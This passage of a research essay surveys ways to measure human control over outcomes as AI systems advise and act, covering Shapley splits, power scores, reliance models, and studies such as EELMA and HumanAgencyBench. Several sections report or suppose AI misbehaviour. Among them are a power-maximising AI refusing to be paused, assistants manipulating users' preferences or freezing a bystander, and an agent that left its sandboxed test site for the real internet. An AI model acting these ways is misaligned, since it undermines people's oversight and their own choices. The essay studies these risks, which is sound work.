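In the first row, a group can choose whether the light is on only if it includes the person and at least one AI system. The person completes such a group whenever they are not the first to join, which happens in four of the six possible orders. In the last row, anyone can get the light on or off with the others' help, so whoever joins first gets the whole bit.

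The Shapley value also gives every order of joining the same weight. *Values of Games for Information Decomposition* (Kroupa, Vannucci and Votroubek, 2022) studies a wider family of methods, some of which weight the orders differently. With two switches and random outsiders, changing the weights could move one person's share anywhere between 32% and 68% under AND, and between 0% and 100% under XOR. Equal weights are a natural choice if we have no reason to put anyone first.

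Some control may not belong to any individual. *Information Decomposition Based on Cooperative Game Theory* (Ay, Polani and Virgo, 2019) uses a Shapley-style method that credits combinations of inputs as well as single ones. When both switches are random, it gives 1 bit to the pair under XOR and nothing to either switch alone. Under AND, it gives 0.406 bits to each switch and nothing to the pair. Those credits add up to 0.81 bits rather than 1 because the light is on only a quarter of the time. If one switch belonged to a person and the other to an AI system, the bit under XOR would belong to neither. Calculating a percentage for humanity would then require another rule for splitting that bit.

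De Luca has a more basic objection to the Shapley and Banzhaf measures. He points out in *A mathematical theory of power* (2024) that they treat people as either in or out of a group, which leaves out what individuals do and any partial willingness to cooperate.

### A score that penalises inequality

Heitzig and Potham combine people's individual power, their measure of how well each person can attain many possible goals, in a different way. They want an AI system to protect people who have little power, so their score for a population gives extra weight to those people:

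P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−aI)

I is each person's individual power in bits, and the sum runs over all people. The number a determines how strongly the score penalises inequality. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* recommends setting a to at least 1.

Suppose a is 1. For two people with 2 bits each, the sum is 2⁻² + 2⁻² = 0.5, so the score is 1. If one has 4 bits and the other has none, the sum is 2⁻⁴ + 2⁰ = 1.0625, and the score is about −0.09.

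| People's individual power | Total bits | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One person with 2 bits | 2 | 2 |
| Two people with 2 bits each | 4 | 1 |
| One with 4 bits and one with 0 | 4 | −0.09 |
| Four people with 2 bits each | 8 | 0 |
| Two with 2 bits each and one with 20 | 24 | Just under 1 |

The formula follows from a list of axioms. One requires the score to rise when power moves from a more powerful person to a less powerful one, as long as the move doesn't reverse their positions. Another requires the score to stay the same when an all-powerful person is added, which is why the person with 20 bits makes almost no difference.

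These properties may be useful in an AI system's objective, but they make the score unsuitable for calculating a share. The score falls when the population grows, even if nobody loses any power. Eight billion people with 20 bits each would score about −12.9. Since the score can be negative, there may be no meaningful total to divide by. Including AI systems wouldn't help, because a very powerful system would hardly change the result.

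The scores for separate parts of life don't add up either. Suppose one person has 2 bits of power at work and none at home, while another has the reverse. The score is −0.32 for each setting. If the two settings are unconnected, each person has 2 bits overall, and the score for their lives as a whole is 1. Heitzig and Potham note that they can require this additivity only when there is just one person.

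The number a also determines how strongly the score protects someone's last bit of choice. If everyone starts with 1 bit and a is 1, no gain to one person can make up for another losing their only bit, but gains to two people can, if both end up with more than 2 bits. When a is 3, it takes gains to at least eight people. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such strong protection might seem extreme, and suggest that the idea of minimal individual rights could justify it.

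Because the score starts from individuals, it can leave out what they control together. Under XOR, each of the two people attains either state of the light half the time if the other's goal is unknown. With an exponent of 2, and excluding the goal that describes the present state, each has −1 bit of individual power, so their score is −2. Yet they could control the light completely by coordinating. Heitzig and Potham mention an alternative that would also measure how well groups can attain collective goals.

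### When helping one person disempowers another

A total can also hide a transfer of control from one person to another. Yang and colleagues tested how often this happens when an AI assistant helps only one of two people. They generated 400 random layouts of a 5 × 5 grid with walls and movable boxes, each containing an assistant, the user it was supposed to help, and a bystander. The user and the bystander were simulated people who followed planned paths to their own goals. Whenever one reached a goal, a new goal appeared elsewhere.

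The researchers trained some assistants to increase the user's effective empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither kind of training took the bystander into account. The researchers then compared the bystander's effective empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. They estimated effective empowerment from how much one move revealed about the bystander's position three steps later, with the other moves chosen at random.

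| What the assistant could do | Bystander lost empowerment: assistant trained to empower the user | Bystander lost empowerment: assistant trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Each row covers 100 layouts. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of them, depending on the assistant's abilities and training. For assistants trained to empower the user, the range was 27% to 56%.

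More capable assistants didn't always do more harm. Among those trained to empower the user, the rate fell from 56% to 31% when the assistant could move any box instead of only adjacent ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that being able to move any box gave the assistant more ways to help the user without obstructing the bystander. The ability to freeze the bystander for three steps affected assistants very differently depending on their training. Those trained to infer the user's goal used it often, perhaps because the bystander's movements interfered with the user. The others had less reason to do so, because they were trained on the assumption that the bystander would move at random.

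These percentages show how often the bystander lost empowerment, not how much they lost. The researchers counted any decrease, so a rate near 50% could mean that the assistant helped and harmed bystanders about equally often. The 96% is much stronger evidence of a systematic effect. The baseline is a random assistant, which may sometimes have frozen the bystander by chance. That would lower the baseline in the last row and could explain part of the fall to 27%.

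Yang and colleagues also tried training an assistant to increase the sum of both people's empowerment. They used 106 layouts in which an assistant trained to help only the user had disempowered the bystander. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user reached fewer goals. The sum weighted both people equally, though the researchers say there is no objectively correct way to choose the weights. An assistant would also need to know what actions each bystander could take, which may be unrealistic in a crowd.

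### Humanity as one agent or many

Yang and colleagues call this sum "joint empowerment". *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020) uses the same term for the maximum information that everyone's combined actions can carry to the next state, as if the group were a single agent. This second quantity is never lower than any one member's empowerment. For the two switches, it is 1 bit under every rule, while the sum is zero under XOR.

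Treating humanity as one agent in this way includes everything people could do by acting together, but it loses all information about who is in control. If one of the two people took over both switches, their joint empowerment would still be 1 bit, and a dictatorship could likewise score as high as a democracy. Shah and colleagues simulated an extreme case in a flock of 100 agents, where 99 acted to increase the empowerment of a single leader. The leader gained control over its direction and moved against the flock, while the others gave up their freedom of direction and aligned with one another.

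Treating humanity as one agent also assumes that people can coordinate. Everyone could stop using an AI system tomorrow if they all agreed to, but they might not be able to reach that agreement. De Luca gives an example in which four peasants sell their labour to a landowner. If all four form a union, they can raise the wage to its maximum. If only two do, the wage still rises, but those two end up worse off while the others benefit. So a group can have a great deal of joint control without its members having good reason to start using it.

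Treating people as separate agents avoids assuming that they will coordinate, but it can make their control almost disappear. Suppose 1,001 people decide a question by majority vote, and each vote is equally likely to go either way. One person's vote decides the result about 2.5% of the time, which gives that person 0.00046 bits of empowerment. The sum over the whole group is 0.46 bits, less than half of the 1 bit they control together. The chances of deciding the result add up to about 25, even though there is only one decision.

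Whether people are treated as one agent or many can also reverse a comparison with AI systems. Suppose nine people and one AI system each have a switch, and the light can be on only if the AI system's switch is up. The table gives the people's combined share by the Shapley value, counting only guaranteed control.

| The light also requires | Nine people as one agent | Nine people as separate agents |
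|---|---|---|
| At least one person's switch to be up | 50% | 10% |
| All nine people's switches to be up | 50% | 90% |

In the first row, the AI system can work with any of the nine people, so no individual is essential, while in the second row everyone is essential. Within each row, the people's share changes by 40 percentage points depending on how we count them, even though the arrangement stays the same.

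AI systems raise the same difficulty, because a company can run one model as many copies. For example, one person and nine copies could each have a switch, with the light on only when the person's switch and at least one copy's switch are up. The person's share would then be 90% if the copies were counted separately and 50% if they were counted as one system. If the light required all ten switches to be up, the person's share would be 10% with the copies counted separately and still 50% with them counted as one. It seems reasonable to count copies as one agent if they always act together, but copies that serve different users may not.

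For these reasons, it seems better to compare specific abilities than to calculate a single percentage. One can ask what people acting together could guarantee whatever AI systems do, how many people would have to cooperate, and how much control each person has alone. If any one of ten engineers could once turn off a power station and now all ten must agree, people have lost some control, even though humanity as a single agent can still turn it off.

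## Control that passes through AI advisers and agents

Suppose the engineers at the power station ask an AI system whether to turn the station off, and always do what the system recommends. They still work the controls, but it isn't clear whose influence keeps the station running. That depends on how the recommendation relates to what the engineers want. An AI system can carry out people's instructions, act on a prediction of their wishes, or change their wishes.

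### Instructions, predictions and persuasion

The resident of the heated flat might have any one of three assistants. Before any assistant gets involved, the resident is equally likely to want each of the four temperatures.

- **The obedient assistant** sets whatever temperature the resident asks for.
- **The predictive assistant** uses readings from a wristband to work out which temperature the resident wants, and sets it without asking. It is always right, and the flat has no panel.
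- **The persuasive assistant** has no access to the heating. The panel works, but the assistant always talks the resident into wanting 17 degrees.

| Measure | Obedient | Predictive | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperatures the resident can choose | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Empowerment | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Effective empowerment | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| POWER | 0.8 | 0.5 or 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Individual power | 2 bits | 0 or 2 bits | 2 bits |
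| Total variation distance from what the resident would have chosen alone | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Resident gets the temperature they want now | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Resident gets the temperature they wanted before | 100% | 100% | 25% |

An obedient assistant's actions depend only on the resident's instruction, so the resident keeps all their influence. Real instructions usually leave some choices to the assistant. If the resident asks only for "warm" or "cool", and the assistant picks between the two temperatures that fit, the resident controls 1 bit of the outcome and the assistant controls the other. Owners who tell an AI system to run their company profitably leave thousands of decisions to it. An instruction also makes no difference if the assistant would have done the same thing without it.

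The predictive assistant always provides the right temperature, but nothing the resident does affects it, so empowerment is zero. The values of POWER and individual power depend on how one models the assistant. The resident attains all four goals if the assistant's behaviour changes with each goal the resident might have, but only one if the model keeps the temperature at today's setting. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* avoids this case by assuming that the AI system forms no beliefs about anyone's actual goals.

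In *Capability and Freedom*, Philip Pettit (2001) distinguishes decisive choice from decisive preference. He discusses Amartya Sen's example of an unconscious patient whose doctors avoid a treatment the patient would have refused, even though they think this lowers the chance of recovery. The patient chooses nothing, but the outcome still depends on their preference. Pettit agrees with Sen that this can be a form of freedom, but adds that people must get an outcome because they prefer it, and must get the alternative if they prefer that instead. Otherwise, prisoners could make themselves free by learning to like prison. By this standard, the resident with the predictive assistant still has influence, but a neighbour whose flat is stuck at a temperature they happen to like does not.

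The persuasive assistant leaves all the resident's abilities intact, so four of the measures in the table show full control. Effective empowerment falls to zero, but any firm preference would also reduce it to zero. Only a comparison with what the resident wanted before, or would have chosen alone, reveals the assistant's effect. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) treats a similar kind of steering as domination, which it defines as one party having enough power over another's information or circumstances to determine what they choose, regardless of their own values.

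### Whether people can still redirect it

Suppose the flat with the predictive assistant also has a panel that overrides the assistant. If the predictions are always right, the resident never touches the panel and the temperatures are the same as before. But the resident can now choose among four temperatures, so empowerment rises from 0 to 2 bits. Pettit calls this virtual control, meaning that an arrangement runs without someone's involvement, but they would change it if it stopped matching their preferences.

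The panel matters when something goes wrong. If the wristband breaks and the assistant starts choosing at random, a resident without a panel gets the right temperature a quarter of the time, while a resident with one can always get it, perhaps an hour late.

This works only if the resident notices the fault, knows how to use the panel and has something acceptable to switch to. A switch that only turned the assistant off would leave the flat at 14 degrees, the only temperature the resident could then guarantee. Similarly, being able to shut down an AI system that runs a city's food deliveries would give people little control if they had no other way to deliver food.

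An override doesn't help against the persuasive assistant. The resident already has a working panel and uses it to select 17 degrees.

It can also be unclear which of a person's instructions should count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore this and order fast food. If the assistant obeys, Alice can't commit herself in advance, but if it refuses, she can no longer redirect it. A rule that lets her lift the ban with a day's notice would preserve some of both abilities.

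Heitzig and Potham warn that an AI system maximising their measure of human power may sometimes refuse to let people pause or destroy it. A likely reason is that the measure depends on what people can attain with the system's help, so pausing a helpful system lowers the score. Anyone who cares about revocability should therefore measure it separately.

### Reliance that grows with use

Whether people can ignore an adviser may change over time. Adam Oberman models this in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*. His main variable is reliance, ε, a number between 0 and 1. At each step, the person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance then changes according to the formula:

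ε(next) = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

- **η** (eta) is the growth rate, the fraction of the person's remaining independence that each message turns into reliance. Flattering or engaging messages have a higher η.
- **δ** (delta) is the decay rate, the fraction of existing reliance that fades at each step.

Suppose η is 0.02, δ is 0.01 and the person starts with no reliance. Reliance is 0.02 after one step and 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0394 after two.

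| Steps | Reliance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.63 |
| Long run | 0.67 |

Reliance levels off when growth equals decay, or 0.02 × (1 − ε) = 0.01 × ε. The general solution is ε = η/(η + δ), which is 0.02/0.03 ≈ 0.67 here. The final level depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so rates of 0.2 and 0.1 lead to the same level sooner.

At these rates, reliance reaches half its final level in about 23 steps. If the adviser then stopped encouraging it, reliance would take about 69 steps to halve.

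### What a person can guarantee

Oberman defines power differently for the two sides. The adviser's power is how far its messages could move events from the person's default course. The person's power is the value they can guarantee whatever the adviser says:

W = max over the person's plans of [min over the adviser's messages of V]

Here V is the value the person gets, judged by a particular goal. The formula evaluates each plan against the adviser messages that would be worst for it, then selects the plan with the highest value. The plan covers only the steps on which the person doesn't follow the advice, and it can't use anything the adviser says. The full definition repeats this calculation for every possible goal.

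Oberman uses two definitions because the questions about the person and the adviser are different. The first measures what the person can still secure, and the second measures how much the adviser could change, giving equal weight to its ability to ruin things and its ability to improve them.

His smallest example has a single state. At each step, the person does either a hard task they value at 1 or an easy one they value at 0. Alone, they always choose the hard task. The worst adviser always recommends the easy one, and the person follows this advice with probability ε. The guaranteed value per step is therefore:

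1 × (1 − ε) + 0 × ε = 1 − ε

At the long-run reliance of 0.67, the person can guarantee only 0.33.

In that single-state example, following bad advice at one step doesn't affect later steps. A little reliance can do much more harm if following bad advice once does permanent damage. With reliance of 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.9, the person in the single-state example can lose at most 5% of the total value. In another of Oberman's examples, the adviser can send the person into a worthless state from which they can never return, and with the same reliance they can lose up to 31%.

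Oberman also proves that more reliance never raises the guarantee, whatever the person's goal. The proof assumes that the adviser can recommend anything the person could do, including carrying on as before. An adviser that people follow more often can cause any harm that a less trusted one could, because on the extra occasions when people follow it, it can recommend what they were about to do anyway.

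### Three parts of a loss

To measure how much a person has lost, Oberman compares what they could have attained at the start, without an adviser, with what they can expect now:

Loss = displacement + lost guarantee − credit for helpful advice

Displacement is how much worse the person's situation has become since the start, even if they ignore the adviser from now on. The lost guarantee is the gap between what they could now achieve alone and what they can secure while relying on the adviser as they do now. The credit is how much better they do with the actual adviser than with the worst possible one.

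Suppose a shopkeeper could originally earn $100 a day relying on her own decisions. She then followed an adviser's suggestion to give up a good location, which reduced that amount to $80. She now follows the adviser's recommendations on a quarter of days. The worst recommendations would earn nothing on those days, so she can guarantee an average of 0.75 × $80 = $60 a day. The actual recommendations earn $40 on those days, which brings her average to $60 + 0.25 × $40 = $70.

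| Part of the loss | Calculation | Dollars per day |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 100 − 80 | 20 |
| Lost guarantee | 80 − 60 | 20 |
| Credit for helpful advice | 70 − 60 | −10 |
| Total | 100 − 70 | 30 |

The total is the fall in her earnings, from $100 to $70. The lost guarantee is a more useful measure of control than the total, because the total can be zero even when a person has lost most of their control. In the single-state example, an adviser might always recommend the hard task that the person wanted to do anyway. At a reliance of 0.67, the lost guarantee and the credit are both 0.67, so they cancel out. The person does as well as before but would have little protection if the adviser changed.

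### Loyal advisers and domination

A good adviser should enable people to achieve more, but the worst-case definition can't capture this. Under Oberman's assumptions, a person with an adviser can never guarantee more than they could attain alone, so following an excellent doctor's advice would count as a loss of power or, at best, no gain.

Suppose a patient has to choose between two treatments and always follows an AI adviser.

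| Assumption | Chance of getting the better treatment |
|---|---|
| The patient decides alone | 60% |
| The adviser behaves as it actually does | 95% |
| The adviser gives the worst advice it could get away with | 80% |
| The adviser gives the worst advice possible | 0% |

Oberman's definition uses the 0%, while *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* would use the 95%, because in its model people's power depends on what the AI system actually does. A loyal adviser therefore increases people's power in that model.

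Oberman bases his choice on non-domination, a view of freedom that Pettit has developed. Pettit imagines a generous ruler who gives his people food, excellent teachers, subsidised helicopters and medical treatment abroad. They live well and can decline any of it, but they have these choices only because he allows it. Pettit thinks they lack freedom, however likely the ruler is to remain generous. If his favour were enough to make them free, they could gain freedom by flattering him. The philosopher G. A. Cohen disagrees about how much this matters. He argues that people have access to anything they actually have, no matter how they got it.

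Pettit's definition of domination is less strict than Oberman's worst case. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) reports that Pettit's definition requires a capacity to interfere in someone's choices "with impunity and at will". An adviser that would face penalties for harmful advice can't interfere with impunity, so the 80% in the table is closer to Pettit's idea than the 0%. The 80% is also higher than the 60% the patient would achieve alone, so an accountable adviser can increase what people can guarantee.

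Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue that algorithms have no will and so can't dominate anyone. But as Hamilton points out, they accept that a bank's lending algorithm could pass on the will of its creators, unless customers can challenge its decisions. An AI adviser's influence may therefore belong partly to the company that controls it.

Domination can also change behaviour without any interference. Hamilton describes someone who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window, because targeted advertisements might otherwise spoil the surprise. A record of how often a system interferes would miss this effect.

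Worst-case measures ignore probability, so an adviser with a one-in-a-million chance of turning harmful gets the same score as one that is certain to. It therefore seems best to report both what people attain with the actual adviser and what they could guarantee if it changed.

### What the model leaves out

The guarantee in Oberman's model depends on reliance being a habit that people can't simply drop. A driver who follows a navigation app two thirds of the time but would switch it off after one bad turn has lost much less than two thirds of their control. The model would apply better to someone who didn't notice the bad turns, or who kept following the app anyway.

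The model also makes reliance depend on how strongly the messages encourage it, not on whether the advice is good, although people often stop trusting an adviser that makes obvious mistakes. It simplifies further by using a single number for reliance, when someone may trust an assistant completely about spelling and hardly at all about money.

People can also use advice without following it. If an app suggests an unusual turn, a driver may infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Oberman's model excludes such responses. He shows that people who can respond this way can guarantee at least as much as the people in his model, but no more than they could attain alone.

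More seriously, the model omits the loss of unassisted skill. Suppose the shopkeeper stops using the adviser and her reliance fades to zero. In the model, she can again guarantee $80 a day. But if she has forgotten how to choose stock, she may earn only $50.

Losing a skill doesn't always mean losing control. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) don't consider people disempowered when they can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. This is reasonable while GPS works, but the lost skill would matter if people had to manage without GPS.

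Oberman also leaves changes in people's goals to future work. In his model, a person who relies on advice keeps the same goals but becomes less able to pursue them. The persuasive assistant instead changes the resident's goal without affecting their abilities.

### When wishes change

Carroll and colleagues study what happens when an AI system can change the preferences by which people judge it. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first showing scores −100 by his original preferences, but it turns him into a believer, so each later showing scores +100. Judged by what Bob wants at each moment, three showings score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Over more than two steps, the best policy by this standard is to keep showing him conspiracy theories.

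Using Bob's original wishes avoids this problem but creates others. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when he starts using the system, it would have to keep him believing them, even if he would later have changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues adapted another example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life if he had it. An assistant that followed his original wishes would push him into becoming a poet and keep him one.

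Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards and found a flaw in each. The table describes five of them.

| Wishes used as the standard | Problem |
|---|---|
| Wishes at each moment | Can reward manipulation that pays off later |
| Final wishes | Can reward manipulation even over a single step |
| Original wishes | Can prevent people from changing their minds |
| Wishes people would have had without the AI system | Gives no credit for helping people improve their wishes |
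| Every wish the person could come to have, all of which must favour the system over inaction | Often permits only inaction |

The same problems affect measures of influence. The resident with the persuasive assistant always gets the temperature they want, so a measure based on current wishes shows no loss. It would still show none if someone removed the buttons for the other three temperatures. *Freedom of Choice* (Sen, 1987) makes a similar point about standard economic theory, which treats consumers as no worse off if every option except their favourite disappears.

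A measure based on earlier wishes detects the persuasion but can also count learning as a loss. Suppose the resident used to want 23 degrees, then saw an accurate estimate of the heating bill and now prefers 17. Their success rate, judged by the earlier wish, has fallen from 100% to zero, and it would have fallen just as far if an assistant had lied about the bill. Carroll and colleagues similarly find that changing the story behind an example, but not its mathematics, can make the same influence seem desirable or objectionable.

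Varying the adviser's aim is one way to investigate the difference. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an assistant promotes 17 or 23 degrees. If the resident ends up wanting whichever temperature the coin picked, the assistant controls the resident's wishes. If the resident wants 17 degrees either way after seeing the bill, the assistant's aim made no difference. But this test can't show whether the influence is legitimate. If a coin toss decided whether a child had violin or piano lessons, the child might come to love whichever instrument the coin picked, and few people would call the teacher manipulative.

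## Estimating people's control from data

Researchers can easily choose at random what an assistant promotes in an imaginary flat, but doing anything similar in a real company or country is much harder. They usually have only records of what people did and what happened next. To estimate control, they have to work out what would have happened if people had acted differently or wanted something else. This is easiest in small games, where researchers know every state and can calculate the right answer.

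### Estimating influence from text

In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Jinyeop Song, Jeff Gore and Max Kleiman-Weiner estimate effective empowerment from written logs. In these logs, an AI agent reads a description of its situation, chooses an action and then reads a description of what happened. For each action, their method, EELMA, estimates the average of this quantity:

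log₂ [P(later state | current state, action) / P(later state | current state)]

The later state comes from a randomly chosen future step, with nearer steps more likely. For example, if a flat is at 20 degrees a quarter of the time overall, but always after the resident selects 20, the ratio is 4 and the selection carries 2 bits. The average number of bits across all the logged actions is the agent's effective empowerment.

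In a simple game, a program could find these probabilities by counting how often each state follows each action. Counting fails when states are described in ordinary language, because the same state can have many descriptions. EELMA therefore uses a language model to turn each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists. It then trains neural networks to pick out the description that actually came later from a set that includes descriptions from other logs. The networks do this once without the agent's action as an input and once with it. The more the action improves their accuracy, the more influence EELMA assigns to it.

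Song and colleagues tested the method on a five-by-five grid with boxes and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between rods. The rank correlation between EELMA's estimates and the true values was between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 means that both rank the states identically. When the researchers varied the wording of the descriptions, counting was typically wrong by 0.30 bits in the grid and 0.44 bits in the puzzle, compared with 0.05 and 0.13 bits for EELMA. An error of 0.13 bits is still large for the puzzle, where one agent's empowerment averaged only 0.29 bits, so EELMA's rankings are more trustworthy than the amounts it estimates.

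Nobody knows the agents' true empowerment in realistic tasks, so the researchers compared EELMA's estimates with how well the agents performed. They ran four language models on copies of a code-hosting site, a discussion forum, an online shop and the shop's administration panel. The estimates correlated with performance at 0.83 to 0.94 on three of the sites but had no clear relationship with it in the shop, where the agents may have struggled more with reasoning about prices than with finding pages. Across all four sites together, the correlation was 0.39.

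Some of the errors resemble the case of the panel display with 64 colours, which added six bits of useless control. One model left the copied forum in 40% of its attempts and browsed the real internet, which raised its estimated empowerment without completing its tasks. In a test of customer service for a retailer, all the models failed at least 93% of the tasks. The smaller ones made many invalid requests, and EELMA counted the variety of error messages they received as influence.

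EELMA was better at identifying an important moment. In one version of the administration panel, the agent had to find a username and password before it could do anything else. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.09. The true value can't be negative, so the second figure also shows the size of the approximation error. EELMA subtracts one approximation from another, so its estimate can be too high or too low.

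All these figures describe the influence of AI agents. To apply the method to people, researchers would need logs of people's actions and the state of the world afterwards, such as tenants' requests to a building manager and the later condition of their flats. They would also have to account for causes missing from the logs. This problem doesn't arise in the games, where the current state includes everything that affects what happens next, apart from the agent's action and chance. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and people carry umbrellas whenever a forecast predicts rain. If the forecast is right 90% of the time and the log leaves it out, carrying umbrellas will appear to have 0.531 bits of influence over the weather.

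Researchers could avoid this mistake by choosing some of the actions at random. If a coin toss decided who carried an umbrella, umbrellas would no longer predict rain. But even a perfect estimate of effective empowerment would miss influence that people have but don't use, such as the influence of the resident who always chooses 20 degrees.

### Signs of disempowerment in conversations

Sharma and colleagues, including researchers at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has inaccurate beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values. In one of their examples, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince this person that the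 forest is scrubland, pressure them into putting economic needs first, or write a public comment for them that misrepresents their view.

The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mainly looked for the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to a doctor's control over a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient knows about them, which creates the potential even if the doctor always acts in the patient's interest. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential.

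More than 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that this kind of distortion had actually happened | 0.048% |
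| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about software development | Below 1% |

The figures 0.048 and 0.076 cover different sets of conversations, because the researchers looked for actual distortion in moderate cases as well as severe ones. Dividing the first by the second therefore doesn't show that the harm became real in 63% of severe cases. The figures for actual disempowerment are also probably too low. Some users sent messages that Claude had written and later told it "it wasn't me", but others may have had the same regret without mentioning it. The researchers found no cases in which an assistant had actually distorted someone's value judgements, but this isn't very reassuring because a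 person whose values have changed may see nothing to complain about.

The study doesn't estimate what users would have believed or done without Claude. If someone arrives convinced that their family is spying on them and Claude agrees, the conversation gets the same rating whether or not the agreement strengthened the belief. To measure the effect, researchers could randomly assign users to different versions of an assistant and ask them weeks later what they believe and have done.

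The definition also leaves out most of what outcome-based measures count. Sharma and colleagues say that even a prisoner can be empowered within their situation. By that standard, the neighbour with the dead heating panel isn't disempowered as long as they know it is dead and act sensibly. The study is therefore about the kind of influence the persuasive assistant had over the resident, and provides little evidence about whether people can change what happens.

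The study does show that satisfaction is a poor guide to control. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Among conversations that users rated, the share with this potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't explain the rise, since the kind of people who leave ratings may also have changed.

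### Rating assistants instead of people

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI assistants support human agency, which they define as the capacity to willfully shape one's future by taking action. They used a language model to write 3,000 messages from imaginary users, 500 for each of six behaviours, and sent them to 25 AI models. Another model scored each reply, starting from ten points and deducting some for each fault.

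| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for help but leaves out crucial information | 24% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Wants to decide by an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes | 42% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a paragraph of facts | 40% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision for them | 39% |
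| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance on a problem without the answer | 34% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33% |

A good score on one behaviour didn't guarantee a good score on another. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation, with 25%. Newer models weren't always better. Three versions of Claude 3.5 scored around 90% for maintaining social boundaries, while the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%.

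The scores depend on disputed judgements about what helps people. An assistant gets a high score for declining to make a major life decision, even when the user has asked it to decide. An experienced user may prefer a good guess to a clarifying question. The researchers asked 468 people to rate 900 of the replies, and the raters often disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the average rater's agreement with the other raters' mean score was 0.32, and the AI judge's agreement with the human average was 0.58.

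The conversations involved no real users and each ended after one reply, so the test can't show what anyone would do next. Sturgeon and colleagues call it a diagnostic tool and advise developers not to optimise for the scores. They suggest randomised trials of the behaviours, for example in education. A trial could show whether students whose assistant encourages learning can later solve problems that other students can't.

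### When a person and an AI system decide together

In many decisions, an AI system now makes a recommendation and a person can reject it. The override rate, the share of recommendations that the person rejects, is not enough to measure the person's control, because the same rate is compatible with both complete control and no control.

Suppose three banks each use an AI system to recommend whether to approve loans, and loan officers at all three reject 2% of the recommendations.

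- **At the first bank**, officers always follow their own judgement, which happens to match the AI system's 98% of the time.
- **At the second bank**, officers accept every recommendation without reading it but press the wrong button 2% of the time.
- **At the third bank**, officers behave as they do at the first, but software at head office later restores the AI system's original decision.

To find the difference, researchers could choose by coin toss which recommendation the officers see. They could then use Dahl's measure, which is the probability of approval when the system recommends approval minus the probability of approval when it recommends rejection. The same subtraction works for the officers' own judgement. In the table, 1 means the input fully determines the final decision and 0 means it has no effect.

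| Bank | Normal override rate | Override rate with random recommendations | Effect of the recommendation | Effect of the officer's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2% | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 2% | 2% | 0.96 | 0 |
| Third | 2% | 50% | 1 | 0 |

Randomizing the recommendations shows that officers at the second bank aren't exercising any judgement. To tell the first bank from the third, someone also has to check which loans the banks actually pay out.

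Override rates can also change when control doesn't. If engineers improve the AI system at the first bank so that it agrees with the officers 99.5% of the time, the override rate falls to 0.5%, but the officers still decide every case. The rate also depends on which cases people see. If a system sends 5% of applications to an officer, who rejects half of its recommendations on them, the override rate is 50% of reviewed cases but 2.5% of all cases. Acceptance rates have the same problem. In the coding study by Ellis and colleagues, programmers accepted more of the assistant's suggestions, possibly because the suggestions were better or because the programmers checked them less carefully.

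Giving real customers random decisions would be unfair, so a bank would have to run this experiment on copies of old applications. Officers might be more careful if they knew it was a test. The researchers would also need to know what each officer thought before seeing the recommendation. An officer who changes their mind afterwards may have noticed something they had missed, or may have deferred to the recommendation. Including some recommendations with obvious errors would help distinguish these explanations.

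Experiments with people and AI systems often measure how well the pair performs. Du and colleagues, for example, varied the software copilot in a simulated spacecraft and recorded how often people landed successfully. They could also have measured the pilots' control by randomly changing the landing site each pilot was aiming for, without telling the copilot, and recording whether the spacecraft's path changed to match.

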